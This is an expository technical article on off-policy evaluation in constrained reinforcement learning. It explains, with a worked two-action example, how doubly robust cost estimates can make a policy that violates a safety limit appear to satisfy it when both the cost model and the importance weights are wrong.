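# How misspecified cost models make violated safety constraints look satisfied

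## Checking a safety limit from recorded data

A decision policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, such as which treatment to give a patient, which advertisement to show on a web page, or which course to steer a ship. Before an organisation replaces a policy, it may have to show that the new one will keep harm below some limit, often using only records of what happened under the old one. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. A common method estimates cost with a learned model, then corrects the estimate using the model's errors on those records. The result is right on average if either the model or the correction is right. If both are wrong, a policy that violates the limit can appear to satisfy it.

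In a small example, a system chooses between two actions, A and B. Action B is harmless. Action A causes an accident one time in five, and each accident has a cost of 1. The old policy took A in only 1% of cases, so there were about two accidents per thousand decisions. The new policy would take A half of the time, so its expected cost is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 per decision, twice the limit of 0.05. The organisation may not run the new policy to measure this. It has only a file of old decisions, nearly all of them B, and a model that its analysts fitted to earlier records of the same kind. The model predicts a cost of 0.02 for A and 0 for B, which puts the new policy's expected cost at 0.01 per decision, well under the limit.

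The ban on a trial run reflects real conditions. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give expense, risk, ethics and the law as reasons why people cannot just try a policy out. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses ship navigation in the Singapore Strait as its case, a narrow, crowded waterway where no one can let a learning system make its mistakes. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a driving company that cannot put a possibly unsafe controller back on the road to collect better data about it.

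### The limit as a constraint

Some notation makes the problem exact. The logging policy μ produced the records, and μ(a|x) is the probability that it took action a in situation x. The new policy π has probabilities π(a|x). The cost c is a non-negative number that records harm. For a single decision, the expected cost of the new policy is

J(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a|x) · c̄(x,a) ]

where c̄(x,a) is the true average cost of action a in situation x and E averages over situations. The constrained problem is to choose the policy with the highest expected reward among those with J(π) ≤ d, where d is the limit. A policy violates the constraint if its true J exceeds d, whatever anyone has estimated.

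Most real problems run over many steps, and an action taken now changes the situations that come later. The expected cumulative cost is then

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · c(sₜ,aₜ) ]

with sₜ the state at step t and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, harm a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same harm today. The name for this set-up is a constrained Markov decision process, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to Altman (1999). Algorithms typically solve it by putting a price λ on cost and maximising reward minus λ(J − d). They raise the price while the cost is over the limit and lower it when the cost falls below. An error in the estimated cost therefore affects the search for a policy as well as the final check.

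A limit of this kind bounds the average cost, so it does not rule out individual violations. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes this point about a chemical process that must stay out of a dangerous temperature range. In the two-action example, the cost is 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise, so J is the probability of an accident, and d = 0.05 allows an average of one accident in every twenty decisions.

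Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, studied this problem with a fixed set of old data, and believed they were the first to do so. They noted that the historical policies may themselves have violated the constraints. They also recognized that a constraint is harder to check for a decision policy than for an ordinary classifier. An analyst can check a classifier by running the training data through it and counting the results, but this fails for a policy because the data include only the outcomes of the actions taken. A hospital, for example, has a record of how a patient fared on the drug she received, but not of how she would have fared on another. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) addresses a similar problem. It starts from a static dataset of safe and unsafe runs and a limit on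 expected discounted cost, and adds a second limit on how far the new policy may depart from the old one. It also treats the old policy as unknown, which matters for one of the estimates below.

### Three estimates of the same cost

Let the file hold n records, each with a situation xᵢ, an action aᵢ and an observed cost cᵢ. The model-only estimate uses the cost model ĉ in place of the missing outcomes:

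Model-only = (1/n) Σᵢ ĉ(xᵢ,π), where ĉ(x,π) = Σₐ π(a|x) · ĉ(x,a)

The model-based estimate is the average cost that the model predicts for the new policy's choices. Once the model is fixed, a few unusual records hardly change the estimate. However, people usually fit the model without considering the new policy. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, warn that the model may then fit poorly in the regions that matter for the new policy, even if it fits well elsewhere. In the example, only one record in a hundred concerns action A, so a model can be badly wrong about A and still match the file as a whole very well. The model may also be misspecified, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not make it correct. Jiang and Li add that the size of the resulting bias is in general hard to work out from the data.

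Importance weighting does without a cost model:

Importance-weighted = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · cᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|xᵢ)

Each record's weight is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy took it. A record of A has weight 0.5/0.01 = 50, and a record of B has weight 0.5/0.99, about 0.51. Suppose the file has 1,000 records, ten of them of A, and two of those ten ended in accidents. The estimate is 2 × 50/1,000 = 0.10, which is correct but unreliable, because it depends entirely on two records.

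The doubly robust estimate starts from the model and repairs it:

Doubly robust = (1/n) Σᵢ [ ĉ(xᵢ,π) + ŵᵢ · (cᵢ − ĉ(xᵢ,aᵢ)) ]

The second term is the weighted average of the model's errors on the records. The hat on ŵ indicates that the weight used in the calculation may differ from the true ratio w, because it may have been estimated or capped. With the same 1,000 records and exact weights, the model contributes 0.01. The error is 0.98 for each of the two accidents, −0.02 for each of the eight harmless uses of A, and zero for the records of B. Multiplying these errors by 50, adding them and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.098 − 0.008 = 0.09, so the total is 0.10. Seaman and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Introduction to Double Robust Methods for Incomplete Data*, also interpret the correction as an estimate of the model's error, which is then removed.

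A "doubly robust" estimate is right on average, at least in large samples, if either the model or the weights are right. Bang and Robins (2005), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, describe this as giving the analyst "two chances" at a valid result, and note that the protection is lost when both are wrong. The remaining error then depends on the product of the errors in the model and the weights, including its sign.

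Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014) observe in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that the model-only and importance-weighted estimates are both special cases of the doubly robust estimate. It reduces to the importance-weighted estimate when the model is zero everywhere, and to the model-only estimate when the weights are zero. Anything that shrinks the weights therefore moves the estimate back towards the model's prediction, which is 0.01 in the example.

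The guarantee also requires that neither the cost model nor the new policy depend on the records used for the correction, a condition that is easy to break in practice. Jiang and Li recommend splitting the file, with one part for fitting and the other for the estimate.

In problems with many steps, a cost critic replaces the cost model. The critic Q̂(s,a) predicts the cumulative cost of taking action a in state s and then following the new policy. Le and colleagues fit one by repeated regression, which they call fitted Q evaluation. For each record, they add the observed cost to γ times the critic's current prediction for the next state and the action the new policy would take there. They refit the critic to these sums and repeat the process. Averaging the final critic's predictions over starting states gives the many-step version of the model-only estimate.

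Jiang and Li found a neat way to add the correction. They treated every step as a one-decision problem of its own, whose observed "cost" is the immediate cost plus the corrected estimate for the rest of the run. They wrote their method for rewards; in terms of cost, it works backwards from the last step:

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ · ( cₜ + γ · Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ) )

Here V̂(s) is the average of Q̂(s,a) over the new policy's actions, and D is zero after the end of the run. The estimate is the average of D at the first step over all recorded runs. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote this estimate as a single sum and removed the requirement that every run end within a known number of steps. In both forms the weights multiply along the run, and the variance of purely weighted estimates can grow exponentially with the number of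 steps. If the logging policy took A twice in a row, for example, the second step has a weight of 50 × 50 = 2,500.

### Overlap and coverage

Weights can only correct for actions that appear in the records. The logging policy must therefore have had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take, which means μ(a|x) must be above zero wherever π(a|x) is. This condition is called overlap, or positivity in statistics. Thomas and Brunskill note that it typically rules out a deterministic logging policy, which always takes the same action in the same situation.

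If the old policy in the example had never taken A, every record would concern B. The model's error on every record would be zero, and so would the correction. The doubly robust estimate would be 0.01 whether there were a thousand records or a billion, and nobody could detect the problem from the records, because the model fits them perfectly.

Thin overlap is a milder form of the same problem. Seaman and Vansteelandt construct a case in which a variable W takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, but analysts see the outcome for fewer than 2% of the cases with W = 2. The true average outcomes at the three values are 0, 1 and 1. A straight line fitted to the observed cases runs almost exactly through the first two averages and keeps rising, so the estimated overall mean is 0.94 instead of the true 0.67. Analysts could hardly tell from the data that the line was wrong unless the sample were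 very large. The line overestimates the outcome at W = 2 because the outcome levels off there. If the outcome had risen more steeply instead, as harm does in many dangerous regions, the line would have underestimated it.

Coverage is the broader term for how well the data include the situations the new policy will meet and the actions it will choose. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) measures it by the largest ratio of how often the new policy visits a state and action to how often they appear together in the data. This ratio is 50 in the two-action example and becomes infinite when overlap fails. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed data, distinguishes all-policy coverage, which bounds the ratio for every policy one might consider, from the much weaker requirement of single-policy coverage. To check one finished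 policy, the data need to cover only that policy. But an algorithm that searches thousands of candidates can easily choose one that the data do not cover.

### Where the idea came from

The components of this method come from survey statistics. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007) traces weighting by inverse probabilities to Horvitz and Thompson, who proposed it in 1952 for surveys whose designers had set the sampling probabilities themselves. In 1976, Cassel, Särndal and Wretman combined such weights with a regression model. *Generalized Regression Estimation and Pareto πps* (Rosén, 2000) calls their work the embryo of the generalised regression estimator. These survey statisticians already knew their weights and added the model to make their estimates more precise.

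James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and colleagues developed a closely related estimator in the 1990s while studying missing data, where nobody sets the probability that a patient skips a visit, so the analyst has to model it. Their aim was also efficiency. According to Seaman and Vansteelandt, Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins noticed only in 1999 that the estimate also remains valid when the model of the missingness is wrong, as long as the model of the outcome is right.

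Dudík, Langford and Li brought the method to contextual bandits, which are one-decision problems where the system sees a situation, acts, and learns the outcome of that action only. An action not taken corresponds to a person who did not answer the survey. Jiang and Li then extended the method to sequences of decisions, and Thomas and Brunskill followed within months. There was good reason to expect the method to transfer well, since a computer system can store the probability with which it took each action, and its operators then know the weights exactly. But Dudík, Erhan and colleagues cautioned in 2014 that engineering constraints make a perfect record of those probabilities rare in complex applications such as web search.

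### Why the direction of the error matters

If the estimated cost is too high, a good policy stays unused and the organisation forgoes some reward. If it is too low, a policy whose true cost exceeds the limit can pass the check (a false pass) and go into operation, where accidents are the first evidence that it is unsafe. With this imbalance in mind, Jiang and Li tested their estimator as a way to screen policies, aiming to accept more good ones without accepting more bad ones.

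Mean squared error, the usual measure of these estimators, treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Thomas and Brunskill use it, as does most of the work they build on, and they argue that a little bias is worth accepting if it removes a lot of variance. That is sensible when the goal is the closest estimate, but it can mislead when the estimate is checked against a limit. If the true cost is 0.10, estimates of 0.04 and 0.16 have the same squared error, but if the limit lies between them, the policy would pass on the first estimate and fail on the second.

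In the two-action example, the model-only estimate is always 0.01, which is 0.09 too low, so its mean squared error is 0.09², or 0.0081. The doubly robust estimate with exact weights is right on average but varies from sample to sample, and with 500 records its mean squared error is about 0.0096. The model-only estimate therefore does better on mean squared error, the standard measure, even though the harmful policy passes the safety check every time it is used.

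## The error of the combined estimate, with its sign

When the cost model and the weights are both wrong, a short calculation gives the exact average error of the doubly robust estimate, including its sign. The calculation assumes that analysts fitted both the model and the weights on separate records, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also requires for the exact statement of double robustness.

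### Deriving the error

The true weight w converts an average over the old policy's decisions into an average over the new policy's. For any function f of the situation and the action,

E_μ[ w · f(x,a) ] = E[ Σₐ μ(a|x) · (π(a|x)/μ(a|x)) · f(x,a) ] = E[ Σₐ π(a|x) · f(x,a) ]

where E_μ averages over records that the logging policy produces. The probabilities μ(a|x) cancel as long as overlap holds.

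For the true average cost, this gives J = E_μ[w · c]. For the model's predictions, it gives E_μ[w · ĉ], which is the average of the model-only estimate. The model-only estimate therefore falls short of the truth by

J − average model-only estimate = E_μ[ w · (c − ĉ) ]

The correction should fill this gap. With the weights actually in use, it adds E_μ[ŵ · (c − ĉ)] on average. Subtracting the gap from the correction leaves the error of the combined estimate:

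Average doubly robust estimate − J = E_μ[ (ŵ − w) · (c − ĉ) ]

The error of the combined estimate is a sum over the kinds of decision. Each kind contributes the error in its weight, times the amount by which the model underpredicts its cost, times its share of the old records. Su, Dimakopoulou and colleagues (2020) derived the same expression for rewards in *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* by comparing the estimate with altered weights to the one with exact weights, which is right on average.

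Double robustness follows directly. If the weights are right, ŵ − w is zero for every record. If the model is right, c − ĉ averages to zero for every situation and action, leaving only random variation in individual outcomes. Dudík and colleagues point out that the error also disappears if at least one of the two is exactly right for each decision the new policy might make, so the protection fails only where both are wrong about the same decisions.

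In the two-action example, the model is right about B, so a wrong weight for B does no harm. Action A has a true average cost of 0.20 and a predicted cost of 0.02, which leaves a difference of 0.18, and A makes up 1% of the records. The doubly robust estimate is then, on average,

0.01 + 0.01 · ŵ · 0.18

The first 0.01 is the model-only estimate and the second is A's share of the file. With the exact weight of 50, the total is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, which is correct. Suppose the analysts instead use a weight of 10, perhaps because they cap all weights there to keep the estimate stable. The total is then 0.01 + 0.018 = 0.028. The error formula gives the same result, since the error is 0.01 × (10 − 50) × 0.18 = −0.072 and 0.10 − 0.072 = 0.028. The policy's true cost is twice the permitted cost, but the estimate is only a little more than half of it.

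In Dudík and colleagues' formula, the correction removes a fraction ŵ/w of the model's error on each kind of decision. Here the fraction is 10/50, so the correction removes one fifth of the 0.09 gap and leaves 0.072. Liu and Wang (2019), in *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing*, derived the matching result for capped weights in a system that pays people to label data. Only the workers whose weights exceed the cap add to the bias.

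The model and the correction need separate records because the correction can otherwise vanish. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025) describe one such case in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*. If analysts fit the model by weighted regression with a free constant term, and then compute the correction from the same records and weights, the weighted errors sum to exactly zero and the doubly robust estimate equals the model-only estimate.

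The crudest such model in the two-action example assigns the same cost to every decision. When it is fitted to a very large file with the exact weights, that cost is 0.10, which is correct. When it is fitted with a weight of 10 for A, the cost is 0.02/0.60, or about 0.033, and the policy passes. The zero correction therefore does not show that the model is accurate.

### When the estimate is too low

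The signs of the two errors determine whether the combined estimate is too high or too low. The table adds two variations to the example: a weight of 80 for A, which is too large, and a predicted cost of 0.38, which is too high by the same 0.18. The true cost is 0.10 and the limit is 0.05 in every case.

| | Model underpredicts cost (0.02 for A) | Model overpredicts cost (0.38 for A) |
|---|---|---|
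| Weight too small (10) | Estimate too low: 0.028, false pass | Estimate too high: 0.172, policy fails |
| Weight too large (80) | Estimate too high: 0.154, policy fails | Estimate too low: 0.046, false pass |

A weight that is too small corrects only part of the model's error, so the estimate stays too low when the model underpredicts and too high when it overpredicts. A weight of 10 is therefore dangerous with the underpredicting model but safe with the overpredicting one. The false pass in the bottom right corner comes from overcorrection. The model-only estimate there is 0.19, and a weight of 80 subtracts 0.144 when it should subtract 0.09.

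Overprediction can also make an acceptable policy appear to violate the limit. If A caused accidents only 6% of the time, the new policy's true cost would be 0.03, well within the limit. If the model predicted 0.24 for A, the model-only estimate would be 0.12, and a correction with a weight of 10 would lower it only to 0.102, which is still over the limit.

Su and colleagues consider only weights between zero and the true ratio, as capping produces. This rules out the bottom row, so the direction of the error depends only on the model. If the model never underpredicts, the estimate is on average never below the true cost. Plain importance weighting with shrunken weights can underestimate the cost because it amounts to using a model that predicts zero everywhere, which never overpredicts. In the example, it gives 0.01 × 10 × 0.20 = 0.02.

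Researchers derived most of these results for rewards, where the error in the top left corner of the table is fairly harmless because underestimating a new policy's reward makes an organisation slower to adopt it. The algebra is the same for costs, but underestimating a new policy's cost makes an organisation quicker to adopt it. Su and colleagues call capping "pessimistic" shrinkage because they derive it without assuming anything about the model's accuracy beyond the range of its predictions. When the model underpredicts costs, however, capping produces an optimistic estimate.

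### The condition for a false pass

Suppose the true cost J exceeds the limit d. The average estimate is at or below the limit exactly when

E_μ[ (w − ŵ) · (c − ĉ) ] ≥ J − d

The left side is the estimate's shortfall, and the right side is the excess, the amount by which the policy breaks the limit. In the example, the shortfall is 0.072 and the excess is 0.05. If a policy is only slightly over the limit, a small shortfall is enough to make it appear to satisfy the constraint.

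The condition also determines how much error a check can tolerate. With a predicted cost of 0.02 for A, any weight up to about 22 produces a false pass, although the true weight is 50. With a weight of 10, any predicted cost up to 0.075 produces a false pass, which is almost four times the prediction in the example.

These figures are averages over all the files the old policy might have produced, and a single file can differ. With 1,000 records and a weight of 10, the policy fails only if the file contains at least five accidents. The expected number is two, so it passes about 95% of the time. With 10,000 records it passes almost always. More data reduces the random variation that could make the policy fail, but it does not reduce the error of 0.072.

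### What the absolute value leaves out

Published results usually give only the size of the error. Su and colleagues take its absolute value because they want to minimise mean squared error. Dudík and colleagues keep the sign in a lemma but drop it in the theorem that follows. *Rescuing double robustness* (Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder, 2025) also takes the absolute value, then bounds it by the root-mean-square error of the model times that of the weights.

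An analyst who knew this bound, 0.072 in the example, could still use it by adding it to the estimate before comparing the total with the limit. This would prevent a false pass in every corner of the table, but it would be needlessly strict in the two corners where the estimate is already too high. The bound is also hard to obtain in practice because it depends on the true costs and weights.

The sign of the error matters in practice for systems that learn under a safety limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated costs as the cause of frequent violations during training, even in problems where a safe optimal policy exists. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) cites the same bias as the reason for the poor safety of many methods that learn from data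 gathered under other policies.

Dropping the sign can also reverse the ranking of two methods. *Model misspecification and bias for inverse probability weighting and doubly robust estimators* (Waernbaum and Pazzagli, 2017) derives the signed error in the estimated effect of a treatment when both models are wrong. In one numerical example, the true effect is 5.94. With the same wrong model of who receives the treatment, plain weighting is off by −0.16, and weighting with weights rescaled to sum to one is off by +0.05. The doubly robust estimate is off by −0.02.

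They then compared the methods' absolute errors to find out when using two wrong models gives a smaller error than using one. They found that the doubly robust estimate beats plain weighting only if the model's average prediction is less than twice the average true outcome, with both averages taken in proportion to the error in the weights. In the two-action example, the model must predict less than 0.40 for A.

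Suppose the cost model predicts 0.42 and the weight is again 10. The doubly robust estimate is 0.21 − 0.022 = 0.188, and the plain weighting estimate is 0.02. The true cost is 0.10, so plain weighting has the smaller absolute error, 0.080 against 0.088. But plain weighting passes a policy that should fail, while the doubly robust estimate rejects it.

Testa and colleagues use the term "double fragility" for cases in which two wrong models make the doubly robust estimate worse than either of the simpler ones. A false pass can occur without double fragility. With a predicted cost of 0.02 and a weight of 10, the model-only estimate is 0.01, plain weighting gives 0.02 and the doubly robust estimate is 0.028. The doubly robust estimate is the most accurate of the three, but all three are below the limit.

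Their remedy confines the doubly robust estimate to the range between the two simpler estimates, with some slack on either side. They call the result safe because its error can exceed the larger of the two simpler estimates' errors by at most the slack. With no slack, the remedy would lower the estimate in this example from 0.028 to 0.02. The guarantee would hold, since the error of 0.08 is smaller than the model-only error of 0.09, but the harmful policy would pass by a wider margin.

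### Small errors and concentrated errors

The product of the two errors also makes the method attractive. Suppose the weight for A is 5% too small, at 47.5, and the predicted cost is 10% too low, at 0.18. The model-only estimate is then 0.09 and plain weighting gives 0.095, which are 10% and 5% too low. The doubly robust estimate is 0.0995, which is only 0.5% too low.

Because the two errors multiply, the combined estimate can improve faster than either the model or the weights as data accumulate. If their errors each shrink in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records, the product shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), as fast as ordinary sampling noise. According to Testa and colleagues, when both errors shrink equally fast, n^(−1/4) is the slowest rate at which the standard method keeps its usual accuracy. An analyst can therefore use flexible models that learn slowly, as long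 as the errors keep shrinking. If the model is misspecified and the weights are permanently wrong too, the estimate settles on a wrong value while its confidence interval narrows around it.

The error of the combined estimate also depends on whether the two errors fall on the same decisions. *Long Story Short* (2021) analyses a related problem, in which an unrecorded variable affects both the treatment and the outcome. The bias there is also the average of the error in the weights times the error in the predicted outcome. It equals the product of the sizes of the two errors and their correlation, so even large errors produce no bias if they are uncorrelated.

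In the paper's extreme case, a hidden variable U follows a normal distribution, the treatment equals U², and the outcome equals the treatment's effect plus U. U accounts for all the unexplained variation in both the treatment and the outcome. Yet U and U² are uncorrelated, so leaving U out causes no bias.

The two-action example is at the other extreme. Over the whole file, the model's root-mean-square error is only 0.018, because the model is exactly right on 99% of the records. The root-mean-square error of the weights is 4. The product of the two, 0.072, equals the error of the estimate, so the bound that Testa and colleagues use holds with equality, and errors of these sizes could not have made the estimate worse.

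The error in the estimate depends on whether the weights are wrong in the same places as the cost model. Suppose half of the decisions are made by day and half at night, and the old policy chooses A 1% of the time in both. A has a true cost of 0.02 by day and 0.38 at night, which averages to 0.20 as before. The model predicts 0.02 for both, so it is wrong only at night. The correct weight for A is 50 in both periods. If the analysts use 10 by day and 50 at night, the estimate is 0.10, which is exactly right. If they use 50 by day and 10 at night, the same number of weights is wrong by the same amount, but the estimate is 0.028, as low as if they had used 10 for both.

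In a safety check, there is good reason to expect the errors to coincide, because a small μ(a|x) causes both. When μ(a|x) is small, the old policy rarely took the action, so the records contain few examples from which to learn its cost. If the new policy takes the action often, the action's weight is also large, and analysts cap large weights. This is more likely in careful organisations, because their old policies will usually have avoided actions they believed to be dangerous.

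### The error over many steps

In problems with many steps, more recent methods avoid multiplying the weights along a run and instead weight each recorded step once. The weight w is now an occupancy ratio: the discounted share of steps on which the new policy is in state s and takes action a, divided by the share of such steps in the file. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, give the resulting estimate for a reward scaled by 1 − γ. For cumulative cost, it is

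Doubly robust = average V̂ over starting states + 1/(1 − γ) · average of ŵ · [ c + γ · V̂(s′) − Q̂(s,a) ]

where s′ is the next state. The quantity in square brackets is the one-step residual. It compares the critic's prediction for a step with the cost observed there plus the discounted prediction for what follows, and it is positive on average when the critic has underpredicted the step. The average error of the estimate is

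Average doubly robust estimate − J = 1/(1 − γ) · E_μ[ (ŵ − w) · ( c + γ · V̂(s′) − Q̂(s,a) ) ]

with E_μ now an average over recorded steps. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation*, proved a signed identity of this kind for weights on states, and van der Laan and Kallus give it for weights on states and actions. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) also derives an identity, but uses it to bound the error's size by the error in the ratio times the residual.

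The derivation resembles the one for a single decision. Every state that the new policy visits is either a starting state or the successor of an earlier one, so the critic's average over starting states falls short of J by the average of w times the residual, divided by 1 − γ. The correction adds the same quantity with ŵ in place of w, and the error is the difference between the two quantities. The sign table therefore still applies, with the residual replacing the model's error.

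The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100 when γ = 0.99. Suppose the system in the two-action example faces the same choice at every step. The true cumulative cost is then 10, and the limit of 0.05 per decision becomes 5. The critic alone predicts 1, and the doubly robust estimate with a weight of 10 is 2.8. The doubly robust estimate's shortfall grows from 0.072 per decision to 7.2 but stays the same proportion of the limit.

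An underprediction at one step lowers the predictions for all the steps that lead up to it, because the amount by which the critic is too low at any step equals the average residual there plus γ times the amount by which it is too low at the next step. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) uses this relation in its proof that the error is a product.

Suppose the new policy takes fifty harmless steps and then a dangerous action with a true cost of 0.20 and a predicted cost of 0.02. The critic is 0.18 too low at the dangerous step, 0.178 too low one step earlier and, with γ = 0.99, still 0.109 too low at the start. The residual is zero on all fifty harmless steps because each prediction there agrees with the next one, so examining only those steps would not reveal the error. Only records of the dangerous step can correct it, and if their weight is a fifth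 of what it should be, the estimate remains 0.087 too low.

Errors also carry over from one round of fitted Q evaluation to the next. Van der Laan and Kallus studied a version that weights the regression by the occupancy ratio. In their bound, an error made in one round shrinks by a factor of √γ with each later round. Errors of equal size in every round add up to at most 1/(1 − √γ) times the error from a single round, or about 200 times for γ = 0.99. Without this weighting, they note, the procedure may fail to converge when the new policy behaves differently from the old one.

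Tang and colleagues connect their estimator to a classical result that gives a one-sided guarantee. For costs, the result is that the true value function is the smallest function V for which, in every state s, V(s) is at least the expected immediate cost plus γ times the expected value of V at the next state. A critic that satisfies this inequality in every state is therefore never below the true value function. If the weights are also no larger than the true ratios, the corrected estimate is on average no lower than the true cost. But the inequality must also hold in the dangerous states, and if the old policy seldom entered them, the file has few records to check it with.

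## Why learned cost models underpredict rare, costly events

In the two-action example, the model predicts a cost of 0.02 for an action whose true cost is 0.20. An error of that size can come from the fitting method, missing features, gaps in the data from the old policy, or costs that were never recorded. None of these always lowers predictions, and most can also make a model overpredict. This section treats the new policy as fixed; using the model to search for a policy adds another source of underestimation.

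### Penalties that shrink predictions

Analysts often fit a model by minimising its error plus a penalty on large coefficients. This penalty, called regularisation, stops the model from fitting noise, but it also pulls predictions towards a default value. If that default is zero, the model can greatly underpredict the cost of a rare action.

Suppose the analysts fitted the model in the example to 20,000 earlier records, including 200 of A, and that 40 of those 200 ended in accidents. Without a penalty, the predicted cost q of A would be 40/200 = 0.20. With a penalty, the analysts choose the q that minimises

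Σ (cᵢ − q)² + 1,800 · q²

over the 200 records of A. The solution is q = 40/(200 + 1,800) = 0.02. The penalty has the same effect as adding 1,800 imaginary uses of A that did no harm.

The same penalty would have little effect on the prediction for a common action. If the old policy had taken A in 10,000 of the 20,000 cases, the prediction would be 2,000/11,800, or about 0.17. More data also helps if the penalty stays fixed. With ten times as many records, the prediction for the rare action rises to 400/3,800, or about 0.11. But if the analysts add the penalty to the average error instead of the total, it grows in proportion to the number of records. The prediction then stays at 0.02 however much data they collect, so the model is misspecified in the full sense.

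Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, found the same kind of shrinkage in simulations of logistic regression, the standard model for the probability of a yes-or-no event. They created 45 scenarios with ten explanatory variables, 500 to 3,000 records and event rates of 1% to 10%. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients, predicted individual probabilities with the smallest root-mean-square error in all but one scenario. Yet in the scenario they examined most closely, it strongly overestimated small risks and underestimated large ones. An analyst who chose a method by its average error would pick ridge regression and then underestimate the risk of the most dangerous cases.

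Other penalties raise predictions. Firth's method, which reduces the bias of coefficients in small samples, pulls probabilities towards one half. Puhr and colleagues illustrate it with 5 events among 100 people without a risk factor and 1 event among 5 people with it. The method amounts to adding half an observation to each cell of the two-by-two table of risk factor and event, which raises the predicted risks from 5% to 5.4% and from 20% to 25%.

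### Few accidents to learn from

Logistic regression has a reputation for underpredicting rare events even without a penalty. This goes back to King and Zeng (2001), whose *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* studied events such as wars between pairs of countries. Their explanation also applies to accidents. Suppose accidents become more likely as vehicles go faster, and a dataset has thousands of safe trips and five accidents. We can estimate how fast a vehicle can go without an accident very accurately from the safe trips, but how slowly it can go and still have one much less accurately from the five accidents, because the slowest of the five is almost always faster than the slowest possible accident. The fitted boundary between safe and dangerous speeds therefore ends up too high.

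King and Zeng derived a rough formula for the resulting error in the model's constant term, for a model with one explanatory variable whose coefficient is already known:

bias ≈ (p − 0.5) / ( n · p · (1 − p) )

where p is the share of events and n the number of records. When events are rare, this is about −0.5 divided by the number of events. With two accidents in 1,000 records, the constant is about 0.25 too low, which makes the predicted odds of an accident 22% too low. With 40 accidents in 20,000 records, the odds are only about 1% too low. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, makes the same point in practical terms: 20 events in 1,000 records are a problem, while 2,000 events in 100,000 records are not, although the event rate is the same.

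This bias is too small to explain a tenfold underprediction, and it does not lower every prediction. As both King and Zeng and Puhr and colleagues note, unpenalised logistic regression always makes the average prediction equal to the observed share of events, so if some predictions are too low, others must be too high. In Puhr and colleagues' simulations, the unpenalised model tended to underestimate small risks and overestimate large ones, the reverse of ridge regression. The correction that King and Zeng prefer makes predictions too high, because it is designed to keep mean squared error small even if that leaves some bias. In one of Puhr and colleagues' scenarios, with 500 records and an event rate of 5%, it overestimated the average risk by 38.8%.

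When accidents are rare, a model can also underpredict their cost because its records happen to contain none. Suppose A caused an accident only once in a thousand uses, but each accident cost 200, so that its average cost was still 0.20. A file with 200 records of A would contain no accidents about 82% of the time, and a model that predicts the observed average would then predict zero. If the file contained one accident, the model would predict 1.0, five times too high. The prediction is right on average over all possible files, but most organisations would have a file in which A looks harmless.

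Trained systems can fail so rarely that they provide few failures to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes it fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so another 300,000 would have produced fewer than three falls. They therefore trained their failure predictor on earlier versions, which fell more often. This relies on the versions failing in related ways, and the resulting predictor is better at identifying the starting positions from which the final version is likely to fall than at estimating how often it falls. That was enough for choosing starting positions for new test runs, but a cost model that analysts compare with a limit must also get the size of the risk right.

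### What rebalancing does

When events are rare, analysts often rebalance the training data until events and non-events are equally common. They can duplicate rare cases, discard common ones, or create artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones, a method called SMOTE. All three make the model learn an event rate that is too high. With duplication or discarding, a flexible model's predicted odds grow by a factor of (1 − p)/p, where p is the event rate in the original data.

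In the two-action example, p is 0.002 and the factor is 499. Rebalancing raises the predicted cost of A from 0.20 to about 0.99, and the estimated cost of the new policy to about 0.50. If A caused accidents only 6% of the time, the new policy would be well within the limit, but the predicted cost of A would still be about 0.99. Rebalancing prevents the false pass here, but it also rejects acceptable policies.

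*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect in predictions of whether ovarian tumours were malignant, using data on 3,369 women, about one in five of whom had a malignant tumour. The predictions were about right on average without rebalancing, but rebalancing made the predicted odds roughly four times too high, close to what the formula gives. It did not make the models better at telling malignant from benign tumours.

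In *Tipping the Balance* (2026), Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients. One task was to find undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of the participants had. Duplicating the diabetic cases did not change how well the model ranked people by risk, but it made the predicted odds about 26 times too high. A model of cardiovascular death, which occurred in about 3% of patients, greatly overpredicted the risk even without rebalancing.

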